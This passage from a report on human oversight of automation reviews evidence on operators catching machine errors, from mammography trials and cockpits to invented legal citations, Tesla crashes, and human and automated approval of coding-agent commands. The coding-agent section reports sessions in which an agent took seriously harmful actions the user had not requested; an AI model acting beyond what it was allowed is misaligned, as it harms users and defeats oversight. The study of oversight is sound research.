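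However, payment and feedback also made participants in Shaw and Nave's experiment much better at solving puzzles without the chatbot, raising their accuracy from 42% to 64%. When the chatbot was wrong, accuracy rose only from 31% to about 46%. Wrong advice therefore lowered accuracy by around 12 percentage points without payment and feedback, and by 19 points with them. Each person answered only one puzzle without the chatbot, so the difference between those two drops could be chance, but there is no sign that payment and feedback reduced the harm from wrong advice.

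Feedback had led Dietvorst's participants to give up on their algorithm, but it did not lead Shaw and Nave's participants to give up on the chatbot. One difference is that Dietvorst's participants had to commit to the algorithm or a person for a whole set of forecasts, so a few visible errors could put them off using the algorithm for all the rest. Shaw and Nave's participants could accept or reject each answer separately. An operator who can judge outputs one at a time has less need to decide whether to trust the machine as a whole.

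Participants who had only 30 seconds for each puzzle did not follow the chatbot's wrong answers noticeably more often, but when they rejected one, they were less likely to find the right answer themselves. In Shaw and Nave's combined analysis, people without a time limit or other special conditions rejected about 24% of the wrong advice they consulted and found the right answer in three-quarters of those cases. People under time pressure rejected about 20% and found the right answer in less than a third of those cases. A rushed operator may notice an error but not have time to correct it.

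### What happens when the results are pooled

A researcher could pick from these experiments to argue that people rely on machines too much or too little. For *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone systematically searched 5,126 papers and combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together.

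They expressed each difference as Hedges' g, which measures it in standard deviations so that experiments with different scoring can be compared. A positive g means that people and AI together did better than the alternative. Each experiment's combined result was compared with people alone and, as a much harder test, with whichever had done better alone, people or AI.

| Human–AI combination compared with | Experiments included | g |
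|---|---|---|
| People alone | All | +0.64 |
| The better of the two alone | All | −0.23 |
| The better of the two alone | Decisions between fixed options | −0.27 |
| The better of the two alone | Creating open-ended content | +0.19 |
| The better of the two alone | People were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The better of the two alone | The AI was better than people | −0.54 |

AI assistance improved people's performance by a g of 0.64, which means that the average person with an AI would outperform about 74% of people working without one. But on average, letting the better of the two, human or AI, work alone would have worked even better. The gain on creative tasks came from only 34 results and could be due to chance, although the difference between creative tasks and decisions was statistically significant. The loss on decisions is more relevant to human oversight, because checking a machine's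 output is usually a decision task.

The results depended most on whether the person or the AI was better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from an earlier study, which used the same kind of participants and an AI that was 73% accurate on both. People identifying fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Working together therefore beat both the person and the AI alone on the birds, but not on the reviews, where the AI alone was more accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the machine.

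Participants judging the hotel reviews would have been right 73% of the time if they had accepted every verdict the AI gave. They scored 69% because they changed more right verdicts to wrong ones than wrong ones to right. The same must be true wherever the person decides last and the pair does worse than the AI alone, so the negative averages where the AI was better are evidence of bad overrides more than of blind acceptance. Participants surely overrelied on the AI somewhat, since they let some of its mistakes through, but relying on it more would have improved their scores.

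These results partly support the weakest-link claim, since they suggest that the operator can limit what a good model achieves. But they don't suggest that making the operator more sceptical would usually solve the problem, at least when the model is better than the operator at the task.

Comparing the combination with the better of the person and the AI also sets a stricter standard than many employers need, because they may not know in advance which is better or be allowed to use the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with people alone may be more useful where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. Picking the higher of two scores afterwards also slightly overstates how good the better one is, because part of any high score is luck. That could explain some of the average loss, but not the combinations that beat both the person and the AI.

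Designers often add explanations of an AI's answers and displays of its confidence to help people judge it, but neither feature made a significant difference on average. Results varied greatly between experiments, and about 98% of that variation reflected real differences rather than chance, so the average of −0.23 is a poor guide to any particular workplace. The experiments also covered only tasks that researchers chose to study, and left out any that a person or an AI could not do alone.

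The average loss was not obviously shrinking as AI improved. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people supervise AI, notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction in studies from 2022 and 2023 alone, which could have been the start of an improvement. But *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a much larger, automated follow-up to the 2024 meta-analysis, found a similar pattern. Combinations beat people alone by 0.53 across 1,955 results, and fell short of the better of the two by 0.35 across the 171 results that allowed the comparison. The uncertainty range for the second figure, from −0.52 to −0.18, overlaps with the earlier range, so it isn't evidence that combinations have got worse.

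Nearly all the experiments in the 2024 analysis gave the person and the AI the same decision and let the person make the final choice. Only three divided the work in advance, giving each the parts it did better. In those experiments, the person and the AI together slightly outperformed the better of the two working alone (g = 0.22), but there were only four results, so the true effect could easily be zero or negative.

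## What records of routine use show

Unlike experiments, records of routine use cover real patients, flights and lawsuits, in which the machine makes errors at its normal rate. Their major weakness is that errors nobody notices usually go unrecorded.

The hospital's new prescribing program shows how misleading the records can be. In 10,000 suggestions, the inattentive doctor corrects 40 of the program's 200 errors and wrongly changes 98 correct suggestions. The hospital's log lists all 138 changes, but not which ones were improvements. If staff worked that out, and also traced eight injuries to wrong suggestions she had accepted, she would appear to have caught 40 of 48 errors, or 83%, when she actually caught 20%. If she stopped checking altogether, the log would contain no corrections, and the program would seem to have improved.

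Researchers can count the errors that operators failed to catch only if they later learn the right answer from a source independent of the operator. This is possible in breast screening because many of the cancers that radiologists miss grow until they cause symptoms.

### Breast screening

Radiologists have used software to mark suspicious spots on mammograms since the late 1990s, and the first large studies of routine use were discouraging. In 2007 Fenton and colleagues found that American centres that adopted the software recalled more healthy women for further tests without detecting significantly more cancers. In 2015 Lehman and colleagues, using a larger set of mammograms, found no improvement in accuracy. That software worked differently from today's AI, so these results are a poor guide to current systems.

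In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, yet they still miss many cancers. Screening in Germany found only 70% to 72% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of German radiologists who could add AI to double reading. Between July 2021 and February 2023, 119 radiologists at 12 sites screened 463,094 women aged 50 to 69, and used the AI for 260,739 of them. The software labelled mammograms "normal" if it rated them very likely to be normal, and raised an alert if a radiologist had judged a mammogram normal that it rated as highly suspicious. The alert came after the radiologist's own judgement, so it could catch a mistake without influencing the first reading.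 The "normal" label was riskier because it could make the radiologist look less carefully.

The radiologists found 17.6% more cancers with the AI than without it (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%) and did not recall more women. But they chose whether to use the AI, and the women they used it for may have differed from the others in ways that affected the result.

The Swedish MASAI trial removed that doubt by randomly assigning 105,934 women in the national screening programme to AI-supported or ordinary screening. In the AI group, the software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and gave radiologists decision support as they read. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. In the other group, two radiologists read every mammogram without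 AI.

| Per 1,000 women screened | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| PRAIM: cancers found | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| PRAIM: women recalled | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| MASAI: cancers found | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| MASAI: interval cancers | 1.55 | 1.76 |

An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of the last screening. Of all the measures in these records, the number of interval cancers comes closest to a count of errors that everybody missed. The trial's final paper, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (2026), used it as the main outcome.

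Sánchez notes that in an early analysis of MASAI, covering the first 80,033 women, the rise in detection with AI fell just short of statistical significance. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, reports that in the full results, detection was 29% higher with AI and radiologists had 44% less reading to do, without a significant rise in false alarms.

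The researchers set out to test whether the interval cancer rate was higher with AI-supported screening than with double reading by more than a small margin, and they found that it was not. The rates in HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) correspond to about 82 women with interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group, a difference that chance could easily produce. AusDoc's title, which reports a 12% fall, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, which announces fewer missed cancers, make the result sound stronger than it is.

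In MASAI, radiologists using AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared between screenings. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have surfaced within two years. Some would have appeared at a later screening, and finding them early may have helped, but others might never have caused harm. The European panel views the extra detections favourably because most were small, invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes.

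The trial's results are reassuring about the arrangement as a whole, even allowing for overreliance. A radiologist who reads alone and sees a low score might relax and miss a cancer, but any such miss that surfaced within two years is already counted in the figure of 1.55, which was no higher than with two readers and no AI. If the AI did make radiologists careless, its benefits made up for that. But nobody recorded what the radiologists would have decided without the score, so any effect of the AI on their judgment can't be measured separately, and a catch rate can't be calculated from the trial.

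PRAIM and MASAI are the strongest evidence that people and AI can do better together than people alone. Neither had a group in which the AI worked alone, so they don't show whether the combination beats the better of people alone and AI alone, which is the harder comparison Vaccaro and colleagues made. MASAI also adds much stronger evidence for dividing the work in advance, which few of Vaccaro's experiments had tried. It tested this division on about 53,000 women, with a second radiologist reading only the highest-risk cases.

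Another way to divide the work is to withhold the AI's result until the radiologists have finished their first readings, so that it cannot influence them. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a trial of this approach, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. If the AI's risk score was above a set level, the case went to a meeting of radiologists even when both readers had passed it. Adding the AI as a third reader improved on ordinary double reading.

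### Cockpits

Airlines have no equivalent of the interval cancer, a cancer diagnosed between screenings that can reveal an earlier miss. If a pilot fails to notice that the autopilot is in the wrong mode and the flight lands safely, no later event reveals the mistake. Investigators have to combine several incomplete records to study such mistakes.

The most thorough review of how pilots use automation was done for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013) examined accident files, pilots' own incident reports, and notes from observers on ordinary flights. It concluded that pilots sometimes relied too much on automated systems and could be slow to take over from them. It also concluded that pilots frequently deal with risks that equipment and procedures don't cover, and that safe flying depends on this.

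Both conclusions are credible because each kind of record covers something the others miss. Accident files contain only flights on which every safeguard failed, so someone who read only those would conclude that pilots never catch errors. Pilots' own reports describe many problems that were caught in time, but only those that a pilot noticed and chose to report. Observed flights are the closest to a fair sample, although the pilots know that someone is watching. None of these records can show what share of the automation's errors pilots catch, because nobody knows the total number of errors.

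The regulator's committees have long used the report. *Recommendation 16-10*, from ACT ARC, an advisory committee on airline training, builds on it, proposing the philosophy, policy and procedures that airlines should adopt for managing the flight path.

### Invented cases in court

Lawyers sometimes cite court decisions that chatbots have invented, complete with names and quotations. Anyone can find the error by looking up the case, so these citations are an unusually clear test of whether people check.

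Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, began collecting examples of AI hallucinations in legal filings in April 2025. His database held 206 cases that July (MPR News, 2025) and 2,334 by late November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). He generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, though he says in *AI Hallucination Cases* that he makes some exceptions where AI use was only alleged. He does not try to track every false citation.

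Every entry is therefore an error that the filer missed and someone else caught. The database leaves out errors that lawyers caught before filing and errors that neither the opposing side nor the judge noticed, and both are needed to calculate a catch rate. Nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI, so 2,334 cases could represent a high failure rate or a tiny one. Charlotin suspected in 2025 that there were "many, many, many more" than he had found, but by late 2026 he was telling Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered."

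Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries in the database in October 2026. Of these, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. A lawyer can look up a case in a few minutes, but someone without legal training may not know where to look, or that a chatbot can make up a case.

The number of new cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth quarter by 23 November. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better AI models and tools. If he is right, fewer invented cases are reaching the courts mainly because AI tools produce fewer of them, which could happen even if lawyers have become no better at checking. That would count against the weakest-link claim in this setting. But the counts for recent quarters may still rise as Charlotin finds more decisions. Errors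 may also be getting subtler, and a real case cited for something it did not decide is much harder to spot than a case that does not exist.

*Johnson v. Dunn*, a lawsuit over an Alabama prison, shows how one false citation can get past several people. In May 2025 William Cranford, a lawyer at the firm Butler Snow, drafted a motion for the defence. His colleague Matthew Reeves reviewed the draft and added a citation that ChatGPT had invented. Cranford filed the motion without knowing that the citation was false. The motion also carried the names of two other lawyers at the firm, including William Lunsford, who led the practice group. Three days later, the other side told the court that this motion and an earlier one seemed to contain fabricated citations.

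Reeves could have looked up the case before adding it. Cranford, who filed the document, had the last chance to catch the error, which a colleague's review had introduced. But he had written the document himself and may well have thought the review had made it safer. A second person's name on a document may reassure everyone without adding a check. On the earlier motion, Lunsford and another lawyer appeared as counsel although they had taken no part in preparing or filing it.

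Artigliere (2025), in *When AI Policies Fail*, points out that the firm had written AI policies and an AI committee, and that two years had passed since *Mata v. Avianca* made the danger of invented citations widely known. When the court in *Mata* questioned the lawyers' citations, they submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also invented. In the firm's case, Judge Anna Manasco sanctioned Reeves, Cranford and Lunsford individually.

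Another judge dealt with a similar failure that year in *Lacey v. State Farm*. A lawyer at one firm used AI tools to outline a brief and sent the outline to a second firm, which put its false research into the brief. Apparently nobody at either firm checked the research, according to the C.D. Cal. sanctions order (2025). Each firm could have assumed that the other had checked it. Michael Wilner, the retired judge overseeing the dispute, fined both firms but not the individual lawyers, and called the affair "a collective debacle", the ABA Journal reported.

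### Code that fewer people review

Software companies keep unusually complete records of how people check code. A programmer who wants to change shared code submits a *pull request*, and a colleague usually reviews it before the change is merged into the product. The system logs who reviewed it, what they wrote and whether anyone later undid the change.

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged each month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Output doubled about ten months after the announcement. By then the company attributed roughly 90% of its pull requests to AI.

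| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an automated reviewer checked | 19% | 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

The total number of pull requests more than tripled, partly because more people were submitting them, while the number of reviewers grew by only half. By these figures, reviewers commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, but on a much smaller share of the total. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

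The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results don't show the trouble one might expect if human review had been stopping many serious errors. Human reviewers may have caught few of the serious defects in the first place, or the automated reviewers may have been catching them instead.

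The defects may also exist but have gone unnoticed. Developers have to notice a fault before they can revert the change that caused it, so fewer careful readers could mean fewer reversions of bad code. The merge rate has a similar flaw, since more lenient reviewers approve more changes. He and colleagues accept that their measures can miss defects, outages and code that will be hard to maintain, and they claim only that quality did not suddenly collapse.

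It is also unclear whether reviewers trusted AI-written code too much. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merging. The thinner checking seems to have come mostly from the volume of code. Managers set a target for output without a matching one for review, which is close to what Parasuraman and Riley called abuse of automation.

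Evidence from other projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of ordinary pull requests, and the rate was typically eight percentage points lower for those with traces of AI. The gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors accounted for it. Among "fleet operators", the most heavily automated contributors, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, to below 30%. Contributors in this category therefore already received less review than others before they had agents.

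*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, most pull requests written by a person with AI closed without explicit review. By contrast, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five AI agents drew more comments on average than human ones, although people merged them faster. People may have merged them faster out of carelessness, or because the agents' changes were smaller and easier to judge.

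### Approving what a coding agent does

A *coding agent*, an AI that writes code and runs commands by itself, can delete files or publish secrets before anyone reviews its pull request, so some of these products ask the user to approve individual actions. Anthropic reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users of its own agent approve 97% of these requests, and took this as a sign that many users approve by reflex.

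They may do, but the approval rate alone can't prove it. Let m be the share of requested commands that are harmful, c the share of those that users reject, and f the share of safe commands that they also reject. The rejection rate is then

r = mc + (1−m)f

At a 97% approval rate, users reject 300 of every 10,000 requests. If one request in a thousand is harmful, the 10,000 include ten harmful ones, and users could have rejected all ten or none of them. The approval rate would prove that harmful requests were getting through only if more than 3% of all requests were harmful. If anything, these users reject too many requests, since at least 290 of the 300 they reject are harmless.

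The company also reports that the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before it starts work. They are evidently willing to refuse the agent, though they may reject a plan as a matter of taste rather than because they have caught an error. Many have also arranged to see fewer requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions begin in a mode that skips them entirely.

Experience seems to change how people supervise AI agents more than whether they do. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarises an Anthropic study from February 2026. New users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5%. They may have switched from approving every step to watching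 for signs of trouble. They may also have given the agent harder work that went wrong more often.

Anthropic had to plant errors to measure the catch rate directly. It hired 1,053 testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study, and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected the command 143 times, a catch rate of 13.6%. An automated check that Anthropic had built to replace the approval requests blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

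That is a very low catch rate for an error in plain view, and the decline fits Parasuraman and Manzey's account of attention. The results call for caution, though, because the testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where a bad command could not damage anything they cared about. Those who got through 50 requests may also have been the fastest clickers from the start. Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and it did not report how often the automated check blocked safe commands in this test, so the 89% figure gives only part of the comparison.

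The company's evidence from real work also favored the automated check. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose their own mode, and people doing riskier work may have preferred to approve each command themselves. In addition, an AI model rated the harm, and the company was evaluating its own product.

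## What accident investigations found

Routine records mostly omit errors that nobody notices. After a crash, investigators know that an error went uncaught, and they can use recordings and interviews to work out what the machine did and what its operator could have seen. But they examine only cases where every safeguard failed, so they can explain how checking fails but not how often.

### Patriot and Aegis

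Patriot is a US Army system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at hostile ones. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. The battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters such as the battery's own. The crew sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. A board of inquiry at Britain's Ministry of Defence found problems beyond the decision to fire. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed, and the computer's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were too broad. The battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew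 lacked a wider picture of the airspace. They had trained to recognise generic threats but had little practice at spotting false alarms.

The board thought that if the crew had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed. Waiting could therefore have exposed the error, but it would have been dangerous if the missile had been real. Operators who believe a missile is heading for them have good reason to act on weak evidence.

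The Army had also encouraged crews to trust the machine. According to CSET, the Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default, so Patriot would fire unless someone stopped it. Critics said the training emphasised rote drills over judgement. In some of the 2003 incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the attack on a misidentified target. A review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found a series of failures, "some human and some machine", and criticised Patriot's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software.

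The US Navy's Aegis system is similar to Patriot, with settings that range from manual identification to firing on its own. CSET compares the two because the services use them so differently. The Navy assigns several sailors to identify a radar contact, which they can do by hand even when Aegis is in an automatic mode, and it warns them in training material that the identification equipment may be malfunctioning. An Aegis crew has to reach its own judgement rather than mostly stepping in to stop an automated decision, as a Patriot crew did.

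In July 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. According to CSET, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported it as military and descending. They were fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. The crew might have spared the airliner if they had relied more on Aegis.

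The comparison can't show which policy is safer, because the incidents are few, 15 years apart and from different kinds of fighting. The Navy manual that CSET quotes is also weak evidence of how the Vincennes crew had trained, because it dates from 1991, three years after the incident. The comparison is stronger evidence that an organisation can change which errors its operators are likely to make without changing the machine much.

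### Asiana 214 and the design of cockpits

On 6 July 2013 an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 with 307 people on board approached San Francisco in good weather. The radio beam that normally guides aircraft down to the runway was out of service, so the crew had to judge the descent largely by eye. The pilot at the controls was an experienced captain who was still learning to fly the 777, and an instructor sat beside him.

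The aircraft was too high, so the pilot selected an autopilot mode that he expected to help him descend. Instead, the autopilot began climbing towards a higher altitude that the crew had set earlier. He disconnected it and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. In that mode, this put the autothrottle, which normally maintains the chosen speed, on hold. The pilot did not realise that the autothrottle had stopped controlling the speed, although it was still switched on.

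The crew's target speed was 137 knots, but the aircraft slowed to little more than 100. Both pilots' displays showed the falling speed and a small label indicating that the autothrottle was on hold. Lights beside the runway also showed that the aircraft was too low. The pilots tried to abandon the landing when they were less than 100 feet up, too late to keep the tail from hitting a sea wall. Three passengers died.

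The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates transport accidents, attributed the crash to the crew. It said they had mismanaged the descent, unintentionally turned off automatic speed control, failed to monitor their speed and delayed abandoning the landing. It also listed contributing factors, including the complexity of the automation, inadequate descriptions of it in Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training, and fatigue.

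The pilots could have caught the problem by checking their speed, so this was overreliance in the ordinary sense. It is less clear that the autothrottle made an error, because it worked as Boeing had designed it. The pilot relied on a function that he wrongly believed was active, and a more reliable autothrottle of the same design would not have helped him.

Designers can also change what they ask of pilots. CSET contrasts Airbus, whose aircraft normally block commands that would take them outside safe limits, with Boeing, whose aircraft warn pilots but let them proceed. Each approach has had its own failures. In 2009 ice disrupted the speed measurements on Air France flight 447, an Airbus, and the autopilot shut off. The crew then stalled the aircraft, though its automation normally makes stalls rare. They faced so many alerts that they had great difficulty recognising what was happening,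 and everyone on board died.

Boeing's failure came from departing from its own principles. It added software called MCAS to the 737 Max, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilot, and did not explain the change well to pilots. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The NTSB reviewed those flights and a third that landed safely, and found that the pilots had not responded as Boeing had assumed when it assessed the danger. In effect, Boeing had misjudged how often pilots would catch the software's errors. Overreliance seems a poor description of the pilots' part in this, since they barely knew about the software.

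Both manufacturers' aircraft have very good safety records, and CSET does not claim that either philosophy is better. It argues that a consistent design, clearly explained, lets pilots predict what the aircraft will do. The Asiana crash fits that argument, because the pilot was wrong about what the autothrottle would do in one mode.

### The test car in Tempe

Uber's self-driving test cars had an operator whose main job was to watch for the software's mistakes. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of these cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first time a self-driving test car had killed a pedestrian.

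According to the NTSB's final report, the car first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and each time the classification changed, it discarded its record of her movement. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians away from a crossing. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was likely. Uber had programmed a one-second delay at this point to avoid sudden braking for false alarms, so the car did not sound an alert or begin to slow down until 0.2 seconds before it hit her.

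The car, a Volvo, had its own automatic emergency braking, but this did not work while Uber's software was driving, so Uber was depending on the operator to handle emergencies. She had been looking at her phone for much of the trip and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe if she had been watching the road, and named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

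The same report criticised how Uber had arranged her work. A few months earlier, the company had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. Its cameras could have shown managers whether operators were using their phones, but the company seldom checked the recordings. The NTSB listed Uber's poor supervision of operators and its lack of adequate measures against complacency as contributing causes.

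This is the clearest of these cases for the weakest-link claim, because a person paid to watch the road was looking at a phone. But working emergency brakes might also have saved Herzberg, or at least reduced the force of the impact, even with the operator distracted. Uber had removed or disabled several safeguards that could have made up for a lapse in attention, which left it relying on the operator's attention alone.

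### Drivers who trusted Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot gives ordinary car owners a similar job. It steers and controls the car's speed, but the driver has to supervise it constantly. CSET recounts that Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tried it in 2016 and wrote that he had missed exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls. He added that he knew this was "not a recommended use".

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, examined 956 crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot had allegedly been in use. It excluded 489 of them, for example because data were missing or another vehicle was at fault. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) divides the other 467 into three groups. In 211, the front of the Tesla hit something an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. Another 145 cars left the road in slippery conditions,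 and 111 left it after the driver accidentally turned off the automatic steering.

Those 111 drivers were in much the same position as the Asiana pilot. Each car kept controlling its speed after it stopped steering, so the driver could easily have thought Autopilot was still steering.

For the frontal crashes, investigators tried to work out how long the driver could have seen the hazard. They had enough data to do so for 109 crashes, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024):

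| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

In more than half of these crashes, the driver had at least five seconds to react. Investigators had records of the driver's actions in 135 incidents. In 82% of those, the driver either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

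The drivers had nevertheless satisfied Tesla's attention checks. NHTSA concluded that these checks were too weak for a system that did so much of the driving, and called Tesla an "industry outlier". It also criticised Autopilot for resisting when a driver tried to adjust the steering and then switching its steering off, which could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. The other makers' systems that NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed by themselves. NHTSA also objected to the name "Autopilot" because it suggests that the driver is not in control.

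These findings don't show how often drivers fail to catch Autopilot's mistakes, because the 956 cases are all crashes and exclude drivers who looked up and braked in time. NHTSA also could not calculate a reliable crash rate, because Tesla mostly receives automatic reports of crashes in which devices such as airbags deploy, and airbags deploy in only about 18% of crashes reported to police. The investigation is good evidence that many drivers who crashed were not paying enough attention and that Tesla's checks had not stopped this, but it doesn't show that drivers crash more often with Autopilot than without it.

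Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 and updated their software with more prominent warnings and stricter checks. When NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, it opened another into whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes after the update, with no reported injuries. It also notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, which drivers could easily reverse. By January 2026 Tesla had updated 98.8% of the cars, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), so cars without the new software are unlikely to explain any continuing problem.

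NHTSA is separately investigating Full Self-Driving, a more capable Tesla system that drivers must also supervise. In March 2026 the agency moved the investigation to the stage that typically comes before a recall and widened it to about 3.2 million vehicles, according to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*.

### How a jury divided the responsibility

Courts, unlike regulators and safety investigators, decide who pays for a crash. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot through Key Largo, Florida, at 62 mph when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the Chevrolet, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

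Tesla said McGee was entirely to blame. In August 2025 a federal jury found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. The judge later refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supported" it, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash*. Tesla has since settled at least four other lawsuits over Autopilot crashes.

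The case is now before a federal appeals court. In September, Curley (2026) reported in *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* that the victims' side argues the jury heard enough evidence to conclude that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that defects in the car contributed to the crash. In November, Tesla asked the court to throw out the verdict, arguing that McGee's recklessness caused the crash, not any defect in the car (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

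The 33% is a judgement about responsibility, not a measure of how much the car contributed to the crash. McGee could probably have stopped if he had been watching the road, and his inattention would not have mattered if the car had stopped by itself. Either change might have prevented the whole crash, so the two contributions do not have to add up to 100%.

In any accident where an operator overlooks a machine's error, a change to either the machine or the operator could have prevented the harm. More accidents of this kind cannot show that operators are the weakest link, because each one also involves a machine's error. That claim depends on whether the operator or the machine would be easier to improve, and by how much.

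### The robotaxi that asked for help

In Tempe, the software made a mistake and the operator failed to correct it. In Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo robotaxi acted correctly at first, until a person's answer led it to make a mistake.

At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a bus showing these signals. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent a remote assistance agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed before the agent answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms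 were still out, and the car behind it did the same. Nobody was hurt.

The NTSB's account is preliminary, and the agency has not yet determined the probable cause. It did not report what the agent could see, how clear the picture was or how long the agent had to answer. Shepardson writes in the Reuters report *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* that the passing cars prompted the Waymo to send its question, but the NTSB gives only the order of events.

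The car had correctly stopped and sent the agent a question, but the agent's answer led it to act illegally. This is closer to a wrong override. On present evidence, it was not overreliance, because the car had not given a wrong answer for the agent to accept. Greater scepticism about the machine would not obviously have helped, though a clearer picture or a second opinion might have.

Five human drivers also passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo car did. They had a direct view of it and no machine to mislead them. School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* cites a survey that puts illegal passes of school buses in America at about 39 million a year. One wrong answer is therefore poor evidence that remote agents are worse than drivers at recognising a stopped school bus, though the drivers' conduct doesn't excuse the agent's error.

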